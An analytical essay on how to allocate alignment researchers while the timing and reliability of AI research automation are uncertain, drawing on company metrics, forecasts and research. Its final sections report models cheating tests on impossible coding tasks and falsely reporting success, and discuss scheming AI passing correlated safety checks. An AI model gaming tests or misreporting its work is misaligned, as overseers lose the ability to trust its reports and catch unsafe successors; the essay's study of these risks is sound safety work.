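# Allocating alignment researchers when the timing of research automation is uncertain

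## What is being decided, and by whom?

AI alignment research is technical work to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and to check that they do. A researcher might train a model to stop flattering its users, or work out what evidence would show that a system is not deceiving its overseers. AI systems now do some of this work. Nobody knows when they will do the rest, or whether their results will be reliable. Meanwhile, alignment researchers and the people who fund, hire and train them have to decide who should stay in hands-on technical work and who should move to something else.

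A team of ten might plan to spend the next two years on experiments, picking a known failure such as sycophancy (a model's habit of agreeing with whatever its user already believes), trying training methods against it, and keeping what works. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that they had given much the same job to AI agents, as part of a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic. Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours, repeatedly proposing a method, training a small model with it, and reading the score. Chen, Wen and Kirchner compared the results with 30 ideas from 28 people who had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and up to eight hours for the task. On all seven failures for which people had submitted ideas, the agents found a method that beat the best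 human one, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with $150 an hour for a person.

That doesn't settle what the team of ten should do. The people in the study could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. The agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it overstates their typical performance, and public benchmarks already measured every failure on the list. The paper version has a more guarded title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which drops the word "reliably". Still, ten people working for two years is about 40,000 hours, or $6 million at the study's rate. If agents will soon run the same experiments for a fortieth of the hourly price, the team should probably be doing something else by then. If they won't, or if nobody can tell their good results from their bad ones, breaking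 up the team would destroy a capacity that may be slow to rebuild.

### Three things the team does not know

Research automation means AI systems doing research tasks that people used to do. These tasks range from a single experiment to a whole project, so automation won't arrive on a single date. Hobbhahn (2025), in *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, distinguishes automating a pipeline, where AI carries out a procedure that people designed, from automating research proper, where AI also supplies the ideas. He pictures AI taking over research proper in stages, starting with well-scoped half-hour projects, then four-hour ones, then day-long projects that nobody has scoped, and finally projects lasting months, with ideas as good as a top researcher's. The ten-person team's experiments could become easy to copy long before that last stage.

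Which tasks AI takes over is a separate question from when it does so. Africa (2026) sorts alignment work into four kinds in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, a note written to guide his own team's research and grantmaking. Specified execution includes running a set of benchmarks on a new model or implementing a method from a paper. Open-ended work within a domain includes designing a new test or applying a known technique in a new setting. Formalization turns a vague worry into a precise question, for instance by defining "deceptive alignment" (roughly, a model that only appears to share its developers' goals) precisely enough that someone could write a test for it. Strategic judgment means deciding which directions are worth anyone's time. Africa expects AI to automate these kinds of work in roughly that order. Most of the ten-person team's plan is execution, with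 some open-ended work.

Research automation also varies in reliability. It is reliable if people can trust its conclusions, or check them well enough, to act on them. Otherwise it produces many results containing errors that people cannot easily find. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) links this difference to the kind of research being automated. He thinks much alignment research resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Conceptual research is checked mainly by people thinking about it, which he considers a comparatively weak check.

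These unknowns can vary independently, and the team's best choice depends on how they combine. If agents take over execution within a year and do it well, the team's ten members should spend their time choosing questions. If the agents arrive on the same date but hide their mistakes, people who have run hundreds of such experiments and know what a broken one looks like become more valuable. The team can't learn which situation it faces from a forecast of the date, however good.

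### Where people could go, and what "too early" would mean there

A shift is early if people leave their work before reliable automation can replace it. The resulting loss depends a good deal on where they go.

One destination is policy and governance, which involves designing rules for AI and getting companies and governments to follow them. For example, researchers at the research centre GovAI (2026) developed frameworks for outside reviews of whether AI companies keep their own safety commitments. If people move into this work too soon, their technical knowledge goes out of date, and they may shape their proposals around officials and companies that are gone by the time the rules matter. But the philosopher Toby Ord, in *Broad Timelines* (2026), lists a major career change and rising through government among the things that bring benefits only after a number of years. So even a move that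 is early relative to automation can come too late to influence the law.

People could also stay close to the experiments and build and supervise the automated researchers. Hobbhahn expects the daily work to become directing many of them at once, which includes specifying projects precisely enough to hand over and devising metrics to sort thousands of proposals, some of which may be attempts to game the metric. Here "too early" means that the models are not good enough yet, so tools built around their weaknesses become useless a generation later. Hobbhahn concedes that AI systems on a par with top researchers will make almost all such preparation obsolete. He still wants it done because it could give a head start of some months or years in using each model to make the next one safer.

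The ten could instead remain technical and work on the problems that AI seems least likely to solve soon, which for Africa means formalization and strategic judgment. Since AI is unlikely to automate this work soon, they would lose little by starting before the agents arrive. The danger is that the team commits to the wrong question while there is still little evidence for choosing among questions. Some of the team may also be poorly suited to the work, since someone who is excellent at running experiments may not be especially good at deciding which ones matter.

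Finally, experienced people can train others. This is called fieldbuilding, and it includes teaching courses, running fellowships and managing junior researchers. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, by the careers adviser 80,000 Hours, gives the example of BlueDot Impact, a course provider with seven staff. Its courses have reached more than 7,000 people, of whom nearly 1,000 now work full-time in AI safety. 80,000 Hours, itself a fieldbuilding organisation, assumes that the courses made each of those people 10% more likely to join the field, and so estimates that BlueDot is responsible for the equivalent of about 100 careers. Training people sooner is normally better, because they then have longer to be useful. It comes too early if the course teaches skills that AI will have by the time they graduate, or if it takes someone out of research before they know enough to be the kind of senior mentor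 the field is short of. People also find it easier to move from direct work into fieldbuilding than to move back.

### How many people there are to move

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) is the usual source for the size of the field. It counts 604 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety, at 67 active organisations, and 500 in non-technical work such as governance and advocacy, up from estimates of about 300 and 100 in 2022. AI safety is broader than alignment research because it also includes work on security and on measuring dangerous capabilities. Even a team of ten is about one sixtieth of the technical total.

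McAleese listed organisations, looked at their team pages, LinkedIn and published output, and made what he calls an intuitive guess for each. His count is least reliable for the AI companies. He gives Anthropic 40 technical safety staff, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 and Meta 5, but says he may be missing many employees who work on safety some of the time. One reader of the post noticed that his figures for past years had consistently gone up on revision, and inferred that the true current figure might be 50 to 100% higher, which would put the technical field at 900 to 1,200 people. McAleese attributed the revisions partly to newly added organisations and partly to a simpler model, in which each organisation has its present number of staff in every year since its founding.

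Nobody appears to have repeated the count for 2026. A rough projection from McAleese's growth rate of 21% a year gives about 730 technical people by the autumn. In March, the columnist Olson (2026) estimated in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the AI companies' safety staff might fit on a single transatlantic flight. That suggests a few hundred people where McAleese counted 90, though Olson's "safety-oriented roles" may well include jobs that McAleese left out. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, in an undated comment, was confident that thousands of people work on misalignment, not tens of thousands. So the true figure for technical work is probably above 600, but it depends heavily on who is counted.

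### Who decides

No one allocates these people. Their distribution is the sum of many decisions, each by somebody who controls only a part of it.

Researchers control their own time and can resign, but they cannot always change track when they like. Larkin (2026) points out in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* that programmes for changing track take in cohorts once or twice a year, with short application windows. One of the newest programmes on the map is an intensive course in Washington for technical people going into policy.

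Team leads choose the projects and decide whom to hire next. Hiring is the less disruptive of the two, because it can change a team's make-up over two years without moving anybody. For example, Africa advises his own team to basically stop hiring people to carry out work that is already specified, concentrate on formalization and strategy, and build tools to take over the rest.

Funders can do the same to dozens of teams at once. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, and has been giving substantially more since. Timaeus, a group that studies the inner workings of neural networks, started with grants of $143,000 in 2023, and McAleese counted eight people there in 2025. According to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026),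 it has since merged with another organisation, Resolution, and received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. That is nearly as much as the funder committed to all these areas in 2024.

Training programmes decide what the next entrants know how to do. Two fieldbuilding organisations, Kairos and Constellation, estimate that programmes will train around 2,000 AI safety research fellows in 2026 and about 300 fellows in all other areas. The number of research fellows is more than three times McAleese's figure for the technical field. Whatever established teams do, the programmes are betting heavily that research will remain a human job for a while, or at least that research training will be useful for something else.

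Unlike the other decision-makers, AI companies have the strongest models, the computing power to run them in bulk, and considerable influence over how soon research automation arrives. They can also decide whether safety researchers get to use a new system before or after everyone else. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that most areas of capabilities research, the work of making AI more powerful, will speed up tenfold before safety research does, and proposes privileged access for safety researchers as one remedy. If a company refuses that access, an outside team that has reorganised around supervising AI systems that do research may have only rather weak systems to supervise.

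### Ord's essay on the timing of labour

The question of when to use scarce research labour, which automation now makes pressing, goes back to Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). That essay is about work against threats to humanity's survival, with AI as the main example. Ord asked how the value of an hour's work depends on the year in which someone does it, and described five effects.

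*Nearsightedness* favours late work. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to understand, so early researchers may pick the wrong risk or the wrong approach, or do what others would have done anyway. Three effects favour early work. *Course setting* is finding out that a movement is going in the wrong direction and changing it, which gains more the sooner it happens. *Self-improvement* is anything that lastingly makes a person or an organisation more capable, such as a degree, and starting early leaves more years to use it. *Growth* is labour that produces more labour later. Ord thought an hour of early movement building could well yield a hundred hours of work in time. The last effect, *serial depth*, is the number of steps that have to be done one after another, like building the storeys of a skyscraper. Adding people cannot shorten this sequence, so research with many such steps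 has to begin early. Ord was least certain of this effect, and the business examples he knew of suggested a lead time of a couple of years at most.

He thought it quite plausible that specific research done at the time had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, while work on growth or course setting might be worth ten times as much if done early. Early technical research could still be justified, but mainly for its side effects, such as showing whether a risk was credible or winning academic respect for the subject. The best career advice might therefore change over the decades, from movement building and course setting, to gathering flexible resources such as money and influence, to specialist technical work near the end.

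This sequence depends on two assumptions. The first is that most of the risk from AI was roughly 25 to 35 years away, which Ord took from a survey of experts. The second, which he never states, is that people do all the work. He comes closest to discussing automation when he remarks in passing that later researchers might do a job more easily with tools built in the meantime.

Once the tools can do the research, the last stage of his sequence is in doubt. Specialist technical work near the end was supposed to be where human labour mattered most, but it is also where AI labour would be cheapest. This adds a second reason to wait, besides nearsightedness, but only for experiments that agents can run reliably. If people also put off work that agents cannot do or cannot be trusted with, they would use up the years that serial depth requires.

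The assumption about timing has also changed. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord gives 2038 as his median date for AI powerful enough to take over the world if it were misaligned, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years. The median is close to the old survey's 2040, but twelve of the years leading up to that date have passed. With a range that wide, the ten-person team cannot tell whether it is near the beginning or the end of Ord's sequence.

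## When might alignment research be automated, and which parts first?

Ord's range of 3 to 100 years is for AI powerful enough to take over the world. AI could be doing most alignment research well before that. The best evidence on how soon comes from inside AI companies. Since September 2026, two of them have published figures on how much of their own research AI now does.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic count

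OpenAI estimates how often coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code with little supervision, succeed at tasks its researchers give them. An AI classifier judges whether the agent succeeded and estimates how long each task would have taken a person. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described this method in September, and its sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), updated it in November. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents finished 46% of two- to four-hour tasks without human help in October, up from 23% in March. For four- to eight-hour tasks, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

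These are percentages of the tasks researchers chose to hand over, and the mix of tasks may have changed. The figures understate the improvement if researchers now trust agents with harder tasks, and overstate it if they have learned which tasks to keep for themselves. OpenAI gives a similar warning. The September analysis also left out tasks whose outcome the classifier could not determine, which probably excludes much of the vaguer work.

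The averages combine tasks with very different success rates. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded unaided 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. An alignment team does plenty of monitoring and writes little code of that kind, so its success rate might be higher than 46%. It would still need people available to step in, since OpenAI found in September that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

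An agent-hour costs very little, but researchers run many agents at once, so the help is not especially cheap in bulk either. EconoTimes reports that the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices, up from a little over $600 in mid-August. The October figure is twice the cost of the researcher's own eight-hour day at the $150 an hour that Chen, Wen and Kirchner assumed for a person.

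Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, estimates how much of the company's model-development work is done by AI. The details here come from a Chinese technology outlet's account, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). In August, Claude, Anthropic's own model, "led" about 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. Leading is the second-highest level on a six-level scale that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At that level, the AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt and people only supervise. Over 90% of the work was at the level of collaboration or higher, and none was fully autonomous. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree with 378 categories at its finest level. Claude investigated how people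 and AI carry out each kind of task, and a separate Claude evaluator then placed it on the scale.

The 46% and the 26% measure different things, so it makes no sense to average them or use one to check the other. A task can count as led by Claude even if Claude does it badly. Claude also graded Claude, which is a weakness, but the rise from February is too large for slightly generous grading to explain.

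Neither company's index measures how much faster research goes as a result. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October trying to find out, using internal performance data, staffing figures, surveys and interviews with about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models are getting better at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they used to, and that METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Outsiders can't easily check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in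 October 2026* (2026).

To double the pace of overall progress, researchers have to work more than twice as fast, because they still wait for computing power. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that labour has to speed up about five times for progress to double, and says another group's model implies around eight times.

### Measurements of alignment research itself

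None of these figures separates alignment from other work. Anthropic sampled model development in general, and OpenAI's "researchers" include people who build infrastructure and manage projects. The two companies do publish how much they put into safety work. Anthropic reports how it divides its computing power between AI development and safety research, but cautions that safety research usually needs less computing, so safety's share is a poor measure of effort.

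OpenAI's figure bears more directly on the allocation of people. OpenAI measured contributions to safety and alignment in workweeks, and EconoTimes reports that they rose 77% from January to September, the biggest absolute increase of any research area the company tracked. OpenAI attributed the rise to new hires, staff moving into safety work and the aftermath of a July security incident involving its own agents. So OpenAI was moving people towards alignment research in the months when its agents' success rates were roughly doubling. The incident may explain much of that shift, but an employer with very good access to research agents still decided that it needed more people on safety.

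The study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner is still the closest thing to a direct measurement. In it, agents beat people on alignment failures that each came with a score to improve.

METR has tested models on tasks nearer the opposite extreme. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers then scored. They considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Both tasks are close to alignment research, since alignment researchers design tests for behaviour that nobody has measured yet and spend a lot of time on arguments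 that no experiment will settle.

Performance on ordinary research work seems to lie between these results. The research group Epoch AI gave six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its staff's work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees, according to the summary of the November report in its *Our latest work*.

### Company targets and outside forecasts

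OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. How much meeting that target would change for a planner depends on what OpenAI would count as success, and an earlier target is a useful guide. In September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can do clearly specified research jobs under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. A month later its agents were finishing only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. Both statements can be true because an intern may ask for help. The 2028 researcher is also supposed to work under human supervision, so OpenAI could meet its target on time and still employ many alignment researchers.

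The dates in outside forecasts look much later. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, June 2026).

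OpenAI and the forecasters can both be right. OpenAI has set a target date, with no probability attached, for AI to do one kind of job inside a company that can reorganize around the system. The forecasters gave median dates for AI mastering every office occupation. Alignment research is one of those occupations, so on their view AI should master it by then, and possibly decades sooner. A planner can treat 2047 to 2050 as a cautious late date for alignment research, but not as a forecast.

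METR and the same institute ran an earlier, more relevant forecast on whether AI research and development would speed up threefold by 2029. Domain experts gave this a 20% chance and superforecasters 8%. Those odds look low now that METR estimates a twofold speed-up at one company in 2026.

Other informed people have also been surprised by the speed of progress. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes about half the time. In January Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Within two months a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, up from five, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her software forecasts much too conservative. The 95% interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, however,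 so even current capabilities were uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress this year by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3.

Extrapolating from the recent figures gives very early dates. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's index and projected that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

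These dates deserve some weight, but the curve behind Todd's date covers only a few months and describes the tasks that were automated first. The tasks that remain at the end are, by selection, the hardest to automate. OpenAI similarly says of its own data that, as automation progresses, the least automatable tasks take up more of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck.

### Africa's predictions, nine months on

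People will be needed until the last tasks are automated, so a planner has to know which tasks those are. Africa's note on the four kinds of alignment work is dated 14 March 2026, so it is old enough to start checking. Africa thinks AI automates a task sooner if people can easily check the output, the task is well specified, feedback is quick, training data is plentiful, and the task does not require combining several fields. Specified execution does well on nearly all of these criteria, while strategic judgment does badly.

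He predicted that the execution of most alignment-relevant tasks would be almost fully automated within 6 to 12 months, between September 2026 and March 2027. That period hasn't ended, but the prediction looks somewhat early. OpenAI's agents are far from finishing nearly everything by themselves, even in monitoring, and Anthropic rates none of the work it measured as fully autonomous.

The success rate rose from 23% to 46% in seven months, which means the odds of success nearly tripled, from about 0.30 to 1 to 0.85 to 1. If the odds kept growing at that rate, agents would finish about 64% of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided by March 2027 and pass 90% in early 2028. They would also reach 90% on four-to-eight-hour tasks in early 2028. This rough extrapolation has all the weaknesses of OpenAI's data, and two data points are too few to establish a trend. Still, it suggests that Africa's date for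 execution is off by about a year, which is a small error for a forecast on this subject.

Africa's forecasts of time horizons started from an estimate of 14.5 hours, which he suspected was too high, and assumed three rates of growth. Horizons reach about 1.25 days by October 2026 if they double every 210 days, about 2 days if they double every 129 days, and about 4 days if they double every 90 days. These must be 24-hour days for the arithmetic to work, so "two days" means 48 hours of human work, more than an ordinary working week. Newsroom America gives the doubling time on METR's original plot as four months, close to Africa's middle case, and reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at "at least" 16 hours and said this was near the top of what it could measure without new tasks, so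 the old tasks could not have confirmed a 48-hour horizon.

In that middle case, Africa expected researchers to be able to hand over open-ended experimental work to AIs by mid-2027, but not a full research cycle. In the fastest case, researchers would be managing mostly or entirely AIs by then.

The evidence on open-ended work has become mixed since March. Africa cited FrontierMath, a benchmark whose top tier consists of research-level mathematics, where the best model scored 37.5%. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version of that tier, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI. Africa had also expected well-scoped mathematical work to lag behind machine-learning experiments by 6 to 12 months, but that lag is now hard to see. However, METR found the models no use at all for designing new evaluations, which Africa also gives as an example of open-ended work. A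 mathematical answer is right or wrong, whereas somebody has to judge whether an evaluation is worth running. Whether work can be checked without that kind of judgment seems to predict automation better than how open-ended it is, and Africa's second category includes both kinds of work.

He expected AI to help with formalization as a sparring partner, giving perhaps a twofold improvement, with no step change within 18 months (before September 2027). He also expected no substantial automation of strategic judgment in that period. METR's two judgment tasks support that forecast so far. The tiny share of planning in OpenAI's agent use also supports it, but less strongly, because researchers may prefer to plan for themselves. He described the quantitative evidence on formalization as thin and asked readers to tell him of any good benchmark. METR's tasks add only a little to that evidence.

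Africa bases his funding advice on these predictions. He advises funders to stop paying for implementation capacity, pay for open-ended work and formalization, and invest heavily in senior people with good research taste and in tools that multiply what they can do. Choosing the right experiments matters more when experiments are easy to run. The advice depends on his claim that ideas are the bottleneck. He has some evidence for this, since three of the five research agendas he had in view explicitly list finding the right precise questions as unsolved. But the same note includes Greenblatt's opinion that smart executors are a key shortage. If execution takes a year longer to automate than Africa thought, a funder who followed his advice in March will have spent that year short of people to run experiments.

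He acknowledges that faster automation could also overturn his advice. A new way of checking claims about alignment would make some formalization more like ordinary engineering, and AI would then take over that work quickly. Research taste might also come from general reasoning and search, in which case AI's taste could improve all at once, as its language ability did. He has low confidence in several of his recommendations, including hiring as many people with good taste as possible.

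### Which research areas speed up first

Another way to divide the field is by research area, which is how many people think of their careers. The forecast mentioned earlier, that most capabilities research will speed up tenfold before safety research does, rates five areas of each kind of research on seven factors. Ratings run from 1 to 10, with higher numbers meaning easier to speed up with AI, and each area's score is a weighted average of its ratings. Alignment theory has the lowest score of the ten areas, calculated as follows.

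| Factor | Weight | Rating | Weight × rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| Routine work rather than insight | 1.5 | 1.50 | 2.25 |
| Available data | 0.2 | 3.00 | 0.60 |
| Quality of feedback | 2.5 | 1.38 | 3.45 |
| Limited by labour rather than computing power | 2.5 | 10.00 | 25.00 |
| Low risk of sabotage by a scheming AI | 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Companies' incentive to automate it | 0.5 | 1.88 | 0.94 |
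| Total | 8.6 | | 34.76 |

Dividing 34.76 by 8.6 gives a score of 4.04. Nearly three quarters of that comes from the computing power factor, and without it the score drops to 1.6. Theorists need hardly any computing power, so it would not hold them back if AI could do their work. But this rating doesn't measure whether AI can do the work, and the other ratings suggest that it can't yet. Adding the factors up lets a strength in one make up for a near-total lack of another, which is probably wrong here, because even unlimited labour would not speed up theory if it were the wrong kind.

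Among the other safety areas, scalable oversight (supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) scores 4.76, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) 5.53, AI control (limiting the harm a misaligned model could do) 5.78, and tests of dangerous capabilities 5.93. The average is 5.21 for safety and 6.45 for capabilities. One capabilities area, improving the algorithms for pre-training (the first and largest stage of training), scores only 5.37 because computing power severely limits it.

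The gap between the averages comes mostly from quality of feedback. Capabilities researchers can usually see a metric improve, and their areas average 7.5 on this factor, compared with 3.4 for the safety areas. Without it, the two averages are almost equal, at 5.94 and 6.02. The risk of sabotage matters much less, and removing it did not change the forecast's conclusion.

All these numbers are opinions. The author spent about a week on the forecast, skimmed papers from each area and gave his own ratings. He then averaged them with ratings from Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, giving his own five-thirds as much weight as theirs. He chose the weights himself and says the conclusions are sensitive to them. The scores have no unit of time, so a difference of 1.24 points could mean six months or six years. A planner can therefore use this model to judge the order in which areas might be automated,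 but not the dates.

One commenter objected that capabilities research will get harder to measure as AI improves. Suppose a model does well at most tasks that take a week. To find out whether a change has improved it, researchers must either test it on tasks that take a week or more or find a quicker proxy. Two of the five areas of capabilities research avoid this problem, because pre-training already has a good proxy in how well a model predicts text, and efficiency work holds capability constant. The commenter thought short tests would be enough for many safety questions. Researchers could never run the natural long test, which is to give an AI enough power to take over and see whether it does.

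The author was willing to defer on this point, which has a moderate effect on the result. If the three exposed capabilities areas had feedback as poor as the average safety area, the capabilities average would fall from 6.45 to 5.83, halving the gap. The objection is mostly about the future, since reinforcement learning still improves models quickly on coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

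The bigger difficulty for anyone planning a career by research area is that each area contains several kinds of work. The forecast ranks tests of dangerous capabilities as the easiest part of safety research to speed up, but METR's staff found no use for the evaluations that AI designed. Running a test and designing one belong to the same area but could be automated years apart. The forecast's author suggests that later work should look at tasks instead of areas.

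### A range of dates for each kind of work

A planner therefore needs a separate range of dates for each kind of work. The dates below are for when AI could do most of that work as well as an experienced researcher, with people only supervising. They don't cover whether anyone should rely on the results.

| Kind of work | Range to plan for |
|---|---|
| Specified execution | early 2027 to 2029 |
| Open-ended work with results that are easy to check | mid-2027 to the early 2030s |
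| Open-ended work that people have to judge, and formalization | late 2027 to about 2040 |
| Strategic judgment | 2028 to 2050 or later |

Only the first range has much data behind it. It starts at the end of Africa's window and allows the growth in OpenAI's success rates to slow considerably after 2026. The early ends of the other ranges come from Africa's middle case, Todd's extrapolation and OpenAI's target. Forecasters have underestimated the pace of progress often enough this year that it would be reckless to rule out these early dates, though they are not the most likely ones. The late ends are rougher estimates, based on the absence of measured progress on work that people have to judge and, for strategic judgment, on the Forecasting Research Institute's medians.

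For the ten-person team, whose plan is mostly execution, the first range falls almost entirely within the next two years or slightly more. The team should expect agents to take over most of its experiments before the project ends or soon after, so it would be unwise to hire anyone solely to run them. Its ability to tell which experiments are worth running could stay scarce for another year or for twenty. If the team planned around a single date for "automated alignment research", such as 2032, it would keep people running experiments long after agents could do so. It would also be too confident about when formalization will be automated, since that work might be automated in 2028 or still need people in 2040.

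## Could automated research arrive and still not be fit to rely on?

Those dates are for when AI could do the research. A company can anticipate that point by counting the experiments its agents finish. But someone has to check whether the conclusions are right, and the ability to check may not improve at the same pace.

Some early systems for automating whole research projects were not fit to rely on. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes a study in which AI-generated ideas lost more of their promise than human ideas once people carried them out. It concludes more generally that AI systems are better at producing research than at verifying it.

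In 2025 a team led by Luo examined two automated research systems and found them choosing favourable benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, misusing metrics and selecting results after the fact. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) recounts that a reader of the finished papers could easily have missed all of these problems, which Luo's team found by going through the code and logs.

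Those systems are now old, and anyone who reads the logs patiently can find faults of that kind. Alignment research can also contain errors that would not show up in the logs.

### From proxies to a safety judgment

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute explain in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* how such errors could arise and add up. They leave out sabotage, assuming that the AI researchers have no hidden goals and aren't trying to deceive anyone.

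The plan they examine works in rounds. Today's agents and people study how to align the next generation of agents. They then produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the new agents are not scheming (covertly pursuing a goal of their own). If the risk looks low enough, the company deploys the new agents, which then help assess their successors. If an assessment mistakenly clears a misaligned system, that system will therefore help with the next assessment.

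Nobody can directly test whether a powerful model would do serious harm if given the chance, because the test would risk that harm. Researchers instead use proxies, such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models, and readings of a model's internal activity. Somebody then has to judge how much a good result on a proxy implies about the model in use.

Bowkis and colleagues call this a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, because it has no clear criteria for success and human judgment of it is systematically flawed. Not every fuzzy task is hard to supervise. People can recognise a picture of a bus, even though it is difficult to write down what makes it one. Judging what a body of evidence implies is harder, and whole scientific communities have got it wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible medium, the ether, until Michelson and Morley's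 experiments and Einstein's special relativity forced them to give it up. That delay was tolerable in physics, but in alignment a similar mistake might not be exposed until a misaligned AI is deployed.

People make these errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect them to be harder to find in AI research. Developers train models partly on human approval, which removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the rest. AI also makes mistakes that no colleague would think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. There would be far more research to review, and eventually some of it might rest on arguments that people cannot follow.

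The measured examples they give are cruder than that. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of attempts. Researchers caught these cases because they knew the tasks were impossible. The figures show that models sometimes present failed work as finished. Nobody knows how often models make errors that experts overlook, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure this on research questions with no known answer.

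### Ten checks that share a mistake

Even if every result is sound, the overall judgment can be badly wrong. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent producing ten papers, each with evidence that its successor isn't scheming. All ten assume the same theory of how models behave, so anyone who counts them as ten independent pieces of evidence will be far too confident.

A made-up example shows how far off the judgment could be. Suppose a company initially puts a 20% chance on its new model scheming, then runs ten checks, and the model passes them all. A scheming model has a 30% chance of passing any single check, and a harmless model always passes. If the checks fail independently, a scheming model would pass all ten with probability 0.3^10, or about 1 in 170,000. The company should then lower its estimate to about 1 in 680,000.

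Now suppose that all ten checks depend on one assumption, which has a 10% chance of being false. If it is false, a scheming model passes every check. Otherwise, each check independently misses a scheming model about 22% of the time. Each check alone still misses a scheming model 30% of the time (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.222). But a scheming model now has a probability of about 0.1 of passing all ten, so the company's estimate should fall only to (0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8), or 2.4%.

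| | Independent checks | Checks with a shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| One check misses a scheming model | 30% | 30% |
| All ten miss it | 1 in 170,000 | 1 in 10 |
| The model is scheming, given ten passes | 1 in 680,000 | 1 in 41 |

Ninety more checks of the same kind would leave the risk at 2.4%. One extra check that didn't depend on the assumption, but was otherwise no better than the rest, would lower it to about 0.7%.

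The correlation between the errors of any two checks in this example is only 0.26. Real AI checkers do about as badly. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how one sentence relates to another, such as whether it follows from it or contradicts it, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula counts n checkers with average correlation r as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent votes, so the nine models were worth 2.2 votes, and a tenth would add almost nothing. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges of the same quality.

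The formula overstates the value of the ten checks above. It counts them as three independent checks, which would all miss a scheming model 2.7% of the time, whereas these ten all miss it 10% of the time. An effective number of votes is a reasonable guide to average accuracy, but the danger here is that all the checks fail at once.

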